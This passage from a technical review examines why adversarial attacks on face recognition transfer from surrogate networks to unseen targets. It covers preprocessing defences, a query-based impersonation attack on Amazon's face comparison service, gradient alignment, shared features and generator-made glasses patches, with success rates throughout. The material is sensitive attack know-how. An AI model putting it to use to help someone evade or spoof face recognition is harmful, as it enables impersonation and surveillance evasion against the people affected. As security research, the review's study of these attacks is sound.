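Compressing and blurring the images raised the network's accuracy on TALFW by 20 and 24 points, respectively, without changing the network. Compression alone brought it level with Face++, the best of the four services. A service that compresses or shrinks uploaded photographs could therefore seem much less similar to a surrogate than its network is.

### Preprocessing in the 2025 challenge

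These results describe the services of 2018 and 2020, and companies update their models. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested transfer to unknown systems more recently. The entrants were defenders, and the organisers used one public ArcFace model to generate all the surrogate-based attacks, without access to the entrants' systems, so the competition did not compare surrogates.

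Entrants received normal photographs, photographs attacked with ten methods, and the software that produced the attacks. The organisers then ran a private test using four methods, three of them new. In the resilience track, entrants tried to keep recognising faces correctly under attack. The score was the share of attacks that failed multiplied by the share of correct decisions under attack, measured at the threshold where false matches and false rejections were equally common.

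Only two of the four methods used the surrogate. The other two drew a grid of black lines over the face or altered the most significant bits of the pixel values, and they dodged the winning system 71% and 82% of the time. The overall attack success rate of 31% on that system covers all four methods, so it is not a transfer rate. The two attack columns below show arithmetic means for the surrogate-based methods alone.

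| Team | System | Error rate without attack | Dodging | Impersonation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | FaceNet, with blurring | 4.1% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 0.51 |
| Gradient Ascent, better entry | IR-SE50, with image restoration | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.4% | 0.42 |
| SaeidUCC | Siamese network, with adversarial training | 39.2% | 41.2% | 47.0% | 0.24 |

Tremoço and colleagues credit much of Team-Roma's success to blurring. The TALFW results make this plausible, but they do not report how the same FaceNet model performed without blurring. FaceNet also differs in architecture from the ArcFace surrogate, so some attacks might have failed even without blurring. On transferred attacks alone, Team-Roma did no better than Gradient Ascent. Its higher score came largely from making fewer ordinary errors and better resisting the altered pixel bits.

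Ordinary errors can also make a target seem more similar to the surrogate than it is. SaeidUCC's system made errors about 39% of the time even without an attack, so much of its 47% impersonation rate probably did not come from transfer.

In a separate track, entrants built detectors to flag attacked images before recognition. The winning detector missed 0.2% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of normal ones. A service with such a detector could reject nearly all of these attacked images, even if its recognition network were identical to the surrogate.

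### Amazon's service in 2026

In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on Amazon's face comparison service in March 2026. The attack uses the service's answers, so the test does not measure pure transfer. For each person to imitate, the attacker submits 100 prepared face images and receives a score for how well each matches that person's stored photograph. The scores help locate the person's embedding in the surrogate's embedding space, and a second network generates a face to fit it. The generated face often looks little like the person.

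The attack succeeded on 99.9% of LFW faces at Amazon's default threshold of 80, and on 92.8% at 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The threshold mattered more for an intermediate version of the attack, which succeeded 99.6% of the time at 80 and 46.7% at 99 with the same surrogate and service.

Updates to a service make it harder to compare attack results over time. When Kim and colleagues repeated an older attack on Amazon's service, it succeeded 21.1% of the time at the default threshold, compared with the 27.0% originally reported. They suspect that a newer version of Amazon's model caused the drop.

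Amazon does not disclose its architecture or training data, but Kim and colleagues also attacked public models whose details are known. Their surrogate was a ResNet-100 trained with ArcFace loss. The table gives success rates on LFW at three false acceptance rates, the last of which is one in a million.

| Target | Relation to the surrogate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | Identical | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
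| TopoFR | Same architecture, related training data, different loss | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
| ViT-KPRPE | Different architecture, training data and loss | 99.96% | 99.6% | 32.6% |

At the two looser thresholds, the mismatch with ViT-KPRPE had almost no visible effect. At the strictest threshold, the attack succeeded on that model about a third as often as on TopoFR. As with the patterned face masks, a loose threshold can hide the effect of a mismatch, so a high success rate does not show that the surrogate and target are similar. In a pure transfer attack, which does not have 100 scores to guide it, the effect might appear at looser thresholds.

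The strictest threshold is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues estimated it from repeated samples of 4,096 people. Each sample has 8.4 million possible pairs, of which only about eight can exceed the threshold (calculated here). For the surrogate, the required similarity rises from 0.31 to 0.54 between the last two columns, a much larger step than the earlier ones. A few mislabelled pairs showing the same person under two names could cause such a jump and make the threshold stricter than intended.

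Similarity does not explain every difference in the table, since the attack worked better on TopoFR than on the surrogate. Kim and colleagues think this is because TopoFR's embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, so 100 scores can locate them more accurately. They conclude that mismatch between surrogate and target strongly affects the attack's efficiency, but leave a systematic study of architecture, training data and loss to future work. ViT-KPRPE differs from the surrogate in all three, so its low rate can't be attributed to any one of them.

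How a service reports its scores can add another apparent mismatch between its model and the surrogate. Amazon returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 but does not publish the formula, so Kim and colleagues had to estimate the underlying similarity. A correction based on Amazon's scores raised the older attack's success from 21.1% to 70.9% at the default threshold, but it did not help on the public models. Kim and colleagues suggest that the correction reduced a mismatch between Amazon's model and the surrogate. It may also have corrected errors in the estimated formula, which they did not need for the public models.

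Defences built into a network's training vary widely in how well they work. Tang and colleagues trained a target with defensive distillation, which is meant to make a network harder to attack, but the impersonation rate fell only from 49.0% to 45.6%. Kim and colleagues attacked two ResNet-100 models whose training changed how embeddings were arranged. At a false acceptance rate of one in a million, the attack succeeded 41.3% of the time on one and 0.13% on the other. The more resistant model shared the surrogate's architecture but was far harder to fool than ViT-KPRPE, which did not.

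## Why shared architecture or shared data should help an attack transfer

An attack computed on one network can fool another only if both respond to the same changes. For faint changes across a whole image, this mostly depends on whether the two networks' gradients point in similar directions, and either shared architecture or shared data could make the gradients more similar. This reasoning gives the wrong prediction for stickers. Experiments on face patches suggest that large changes in a small region overfit to the surrogate unless the pattern is made of facial features.

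### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the target's loss, which a dodging attack tries to raise. Let $g$ be the gradient of that loss at the original photograph $x$, and $\hat g$ the surrogate's gradient there. If the change $\hat\delta$ is small, the target's loss is close to a straight line:

$$\ell(x+\hat\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\hat\delta^{\top}g$$

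The attacker doesn't know $g$ and follows $\hat g$ instead. If the change may have a total length of $\epsilon$, the best choice on the surrogate is $\hat\delta=\epsilon\,\hat g/\lVert\hat g\rVert_2$. Substituting this gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta\ell\approx\epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top}g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert_2}=\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2\cos\theta$$

The angle between the two gradients is $\theta$. A white-box attack has an angle of zero and raises the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$, so $\cos\theta$ is the share of the white-box effect that transfers. PGD limits the change to each pixel value separately, and the share that transfers is $2a-1$, where $a$ is the proportion of the target gradient's total absolute value on pixels where the two gradients have the same sign.

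Suppose the target's gradient has length 5, the attacker can make a change of length 2, and the target errs once its loss rises by 6.

| Attack made on | $\cos\theta$ | Rise in the target's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1 | 10 | Succeeds |
| A well-aligned surrogate | 0.8 | 8 | Succeeds |
| A poorly aligned surrogate | 0.2 | 2 | Fails |

An attack built on the poorly aligned surrogate would succeed if the attacker could make a change three times as large, or if the target's gradient were three times as long. Even a cosine of 0.2 is far from chance, since two unrelated directions in an image with 150,000 colour values typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

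Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten eights and nines. They trained each target on 5,900 pictures and each surrogate on 5,900 others, using models that included linear classifiers and small neural networks. The attack kept more of its white-box effect when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's, and they found the same for Android malware. Their only experiment on faces was on poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, so it does not test the formula for altered photographs.

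The formula fits some of the face results. It explains why larger changes transfer better, at least while they are small enough for the linear approximation to hold. It also suggests why attacks between two of Zhong and Deng's networks could succeed far more often in one direction than in the other. Swapping the surrogate and the target changes the length of the target's gradient and the distance to its threshold, even though the angle between the two gradients stays the same.

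But the formula doesn't explain what makes gradients align. Networks with the same layers process a pixel change through similar operations, and networks trained on the same faces may learn to detect similar patterns. Success rates such as those in FACESEC can't be converted into angles between gradients, so they don't show how much either factor contributes to alignment.

### Smooth surrogates

Some models are also better surrogates in general, apart from how similar they are to the target. Demontis and colleagues compared heavily and lightly regularized versions of each type of classifier, where regularization penalizes a model for fitting its training data too closely. The heavily regularized versions had smaller gradients, which made them harder to attack, but they were also better surrogates on average. Their loss changed less when the researchers retrained them on a different sample,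 so an attack was less likely to depend on quirks of one training run.

If smoothness matters for faces too, the best surrogates should often be the hardest targets. Zhong and Deng found this pattern when they varied the training set, with the four networks ranking in exactly the opposite order as surrogates and as targets. The order was almost reversed when they varied the loss function, but not when they varied the architecture. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient lengths are comparable only between models of the same type, which may explain why the pattern did not hold across architectures. The choice of test photographs could also have produced part of the pattern across training sets.

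Tang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a smoother surrogate can help. They gave the surrogate extra training on blended faces, which makes its embedding change more steadily, and impersonation success more than doubled. The training did not help on pictures of objects, so a smoother surrogate is not always better.

Training that smooths a surrogate can also make its gradients less similar to those of a normally trained target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes the choice of surrogate as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. In one of its tests on object classifiers, images made on a normally trained surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 79.9% of the time with pixel changes of up to 8 levels. When the surrogate was trained with mixup, which blends training images, the rate was 57.1% at a mild setting and 31.3% at a stronger one.

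Adversarial training changes both a model's smoothness and the direction of its gradients. *Defense That Attacks* tests hardened and ordinary versions of four small surrogates against eight larger targets, some hardened and some ordinary. The attack changed each pixel value in 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16 levels. The table shows the accuracy the targets retained, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

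| Surrogates | Hardened targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Hardened surrogates had an advantage of 35 points against hardened targets but only 6 against ordinary ones. If smoother gradients were the whole reason, the advantage against ordinary targets should have been larger, so hardened networks probably also rely on features similar to each other's.

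Zhou and colleagues used hardened face networks only as targets, so their results do not show whether such a network would make a better surrogate.

### Features that different networks learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial images to what they call non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that help a network predict the right answer, but that people cannot make sense of and a small change can reverse. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of one person than of another. If two networks had learned to use that texture, an attacker who altered it would fool both.

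*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these findings, stresses that such features also work on new photographs, so they are not just noise in one training set. That would explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on different data. It would also explain why FACESEC's attackers gained so little from having the target's exact photographs, since their other photographs of the same people probably contained most of the same patterns.

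The account explains the effect of architecture less well. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, uses it to explain why attacks transfer regardless of architecture, but in face recognition architecture often makes a large difference. The account could plausibly accommodate this difference if a network's design affects which of the available features it learns. However, unless someone measures which features each network uses, that addition makes the account compatible with almost any result.

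### Nearly interchangeable embeddings

*Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) measured how similar face networks are without attacking them. It compared ten public models spanning five architectures, several loss functions and training sets of 0.5 to 17 million images. Some pairs differed mainly in one respect, such as two Inception-ResNets, one trained on VGGFace2 and the other on CASIA-WebFace.

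For each pair of models, the researchers computed embeddings of 11,856 photographs with both models and looked for a matrix that converted the first model's embeddings into the second's. They then compared the first model's converted embeddings of new photographs with the second model's unconverted ones. The rates below are the average share of matching pairs accepted at a false acceptance rate of 0.01.

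| Comparison | Matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| Both embeddings from one model | 96% |
| Two models, any linear conversion | 95% |
| Two models, rotation only | 91% |

On ordinary photographs, then, one network's embeddings are close to a rotated copy of another's. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that embeddings can be converted this way even between face networks trained on entirely different people. McNeely-White and colleagues conclude that the task shapes the embeddings more than the architecture or the data does.

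If the match were exact for every possible image, all attacks on embeddings would transfer. A rotation $R$ leaves distances unchanged, so $f_B(x)=Rf_A(x)$ would imply

$$\lVert f_B(x')-f_B(x_t)\rVert=\lVert f_A(x')-f_A(x_t)\rVert$$

for any altered image $x'$ and any photograph $x_t$ of the person to imitate. An attacker who closed the distance in model A would close it equally in model B. The actual transfer rates are often far lower than this implies, so the agreement must weaken once an attacker has altered the image. Two networks can agree about nearly every real face and still have different gradients, because the gradient also covers changes that never occur in real photographs.

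The test was also easier than those in most attack studies. Its threshold allowed a false match rate of 0.01, ten times the usual 0.001, and it often averaged several photographs of each person, which hides differences between models on individual images. The conversions worked less well at stricter thresholds.

Architecture and training data are probably not the only factors. Two of the models were ResNet-100s trained on the same 17 million images, but one was trained using only a random 10% of the identities in each loss calculation. The two recognized faces about equally well, yet the embeddings of the model trained this way were noticeably harder to convert to those of several other models.

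### Crossing the factors in image classification

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) built the kind of crossed experiment that is missing for face recognition. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance (the proportion of training pictures in each class). The surrogate and target can match or differ in each of the three, which gives eight cases. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) adopted four of these cases for deepfake detectors.

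Alecci and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google. They trained one network for each combination of source, class balance (four options) and architecture (AlexNet, ResNet-18 or VGG-11), which gave 24 networks per task, or 72 in all. They made adversarial images on each network and tried them on all 24 networks for the same task.

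Attacks succeeded much more often in the four cases with a shared architecture, including the two in which the pictures came from different sources. Without a shared architecture, they almost always failed. The most transferable method came close to 100% success in four of the eight cases when the networks had to tell men from women, the task on which they were least accurate.

This resembles FACESEC's result and may have the same flaw. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned standard networks following PyTorch's documentation, which suggests that all networks of one architecture started from the same public weights. The datasets may also have been more alike than their different sources suggest, since Bing and Google can return similar or identical pictures. The attacks often changed images far more than the digital face attacks did, with a limit of up to 77 levels per pixel value, compared with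 8 in FACESEC.

Alecci and colleagues also tried simple edits that use no surrogate, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. They beat the optimized attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons (calculated), mostly where the architectures differed. The black square was the most effective edit, which is another reason to test face masks and stickers against a plain covering.

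Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested whether laboratory findings hold for the commercial image services of Aliyun, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They used 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack algorithm to make 36,000 adversarial images for object recognition and another 36,000 for gender classification.

Mao and colleagues found that no surrogate architecture was consistently best, and that a ResNet of moderate depth could beat both a shallower and a deeper one. This conflicts with the advice to choose the least complex surrogate, though they measured complexity by layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues varied regularization. The finding also suggests that the stable ranking of surrogates in Zhong and Deng's experiments might not hold for a wider range of targets.

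The gender task used photographs of people, but a network can tell men from women without learning to tell individuals apart. The services also kept their architectures and training data secret, so Mao and colleagues' results cannot show what an attacker would gain by matching either one. They conclude that similarity between models is not well defined in this setting.

### Large changes in a small region

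By the straight-line formula, FACESEC's sticker should have had about three times the effect of its PGD attack on the target, if their gradients were equally strong and equally aligned. PGD could change about 150,000 colour values by up to 8 levels each, a total of 1.2 million levels. The sticker could change about 30,000 values freely, so even if each changed by only 128 levels, half the range, the total would be 3.8 million.

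When the surrogate and target shared neither architecture nor data, PGD attacks dodged recognition 76% of the time and sticker attacks 2%. Stickers made using the target itself succeeded 97% of the time, so the 2% rate cannot be mainly because the cheeks and forehead matter less to a network than the eyes do, though they may matter less.

The straight line is a poor guide over such distances. A better approximation adds a term for curvature:

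$$\Delta\ell\approx\hat\delta^{\top}g+\tfrac{1}{2}\hat\delta^{\top}H\hat\delta$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the target's gradient changes with the image. Increasing the pixel change from 8 levels to 255 multiplies the gradient term by about 32 and the term containing $H$ by about 1,000. Two networks whose gradients agree at the original photograph can therefore respond completely differently to a bright sticker.

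Suppose moving the pixels $t$ levels along the surrogate's attack path changes the target's loss by $0.8t-0.01t^2$. The target's loss is 5.8 higher after 8 levels and 16 higher after 40, but after 80 it is back to its starting value. The surrogate's loss can keep rising throughout, because the attacker recalculates its gradient at every step.

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) observed this rise and fall in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*. They used an ArcFace model to make a glasses-shaped impersonation pattern, then tested it on CosFace and FaceNet models. As they raised the limit on each pixel value, success on the other two models first increased and then declined, peaking at about 40 levels. A pattern that began as the eye region of the person being impersonated transferred better than one that began as the attacker's own, although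 both always fooled the surrogate.

To reduce this overfitting, they allowed only patterns that an image generator could produce. The attacker adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, so a generator trained on faces fills the glasses with shapes resembling eyes and eyebrows. The table gives impersonation rates for 400 pairs of photographs from CelebA-HQ.

| Pattern inside the glasses | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
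|---|---|---|---|
| Free pixels, starting from the attacker's face | 100% | 36.8% | 27.3% |
| Free pixels, starting from the other person's face | 100% | 49.8% | 34.3% |
| The other person's eye region, pasted in | 47.3% | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| Drawn by a generator trained on cars | 98.5% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Drawn by a generator trained on faces | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% |

The two generators had the same design and both fooled the surrogate almost every time, but patterns from the face generator transferred four to six times as often. To transfer well, a pattern therefore had to be restricted and also consist of features that face networks share. This is the best evidence here that attacks on face recognition transfer because networks share features.

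The pasted eye region, a useful control, worked as well on the two unseen models as the free-pixel attack that started from the attacker's face. Much of that attack's apparent transfer may therefore come from weak resistance to any change around the eyes. The face generator beat the pasted region by 21 points on CosFace and 16 on FaceNet, but with FaceNet as the surrogate, it did worse than free pixels that started from the other person's face. Xiao and colleagues chose thresholds that maximized accuracy, so these rates are not comparable with FACESEC's.

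A small camera trial gave similar results. One volunteer wore printed glasses designed to imitate three people, and Xiao and colleagues measured his similarity to each person on CosFace and FaceNet. The glasses made with the face generator scored higher than the free-pixel glasses in five of the six comparisons, though in one of the five the difference was only about a point. Xiao and colleagues did not report how many camera frames would have passed as a match.

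Overfitting predicts the difference between digital attacks and accessories better than gradient alignment does. It may also explain why attacking four surrogates at once helped PGD so much and stickers so little. With only 8 levels per value, an attacker has to find changes that affect all four networks in the same way. A sticker gives the attacker enough freedom to fool each of the four separately, with changes that may not fool a fifth. FACESEC's masks, with only 384 colour values to choose, transferred better than its stickers, which fits this explanation, although part of the difference may have come from the masks covering the face.

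Overfitting does not explain why a shared architecture would help sticker attacks transfer. The target would have to resemble the surrogate even on images far from any real photograph, and shared starting weights could produce that resemblance as easily as shared layers could. Xiao and colleagues did not vary architecture and training data separately, so their experiments do not test this part of the explanation on faces.
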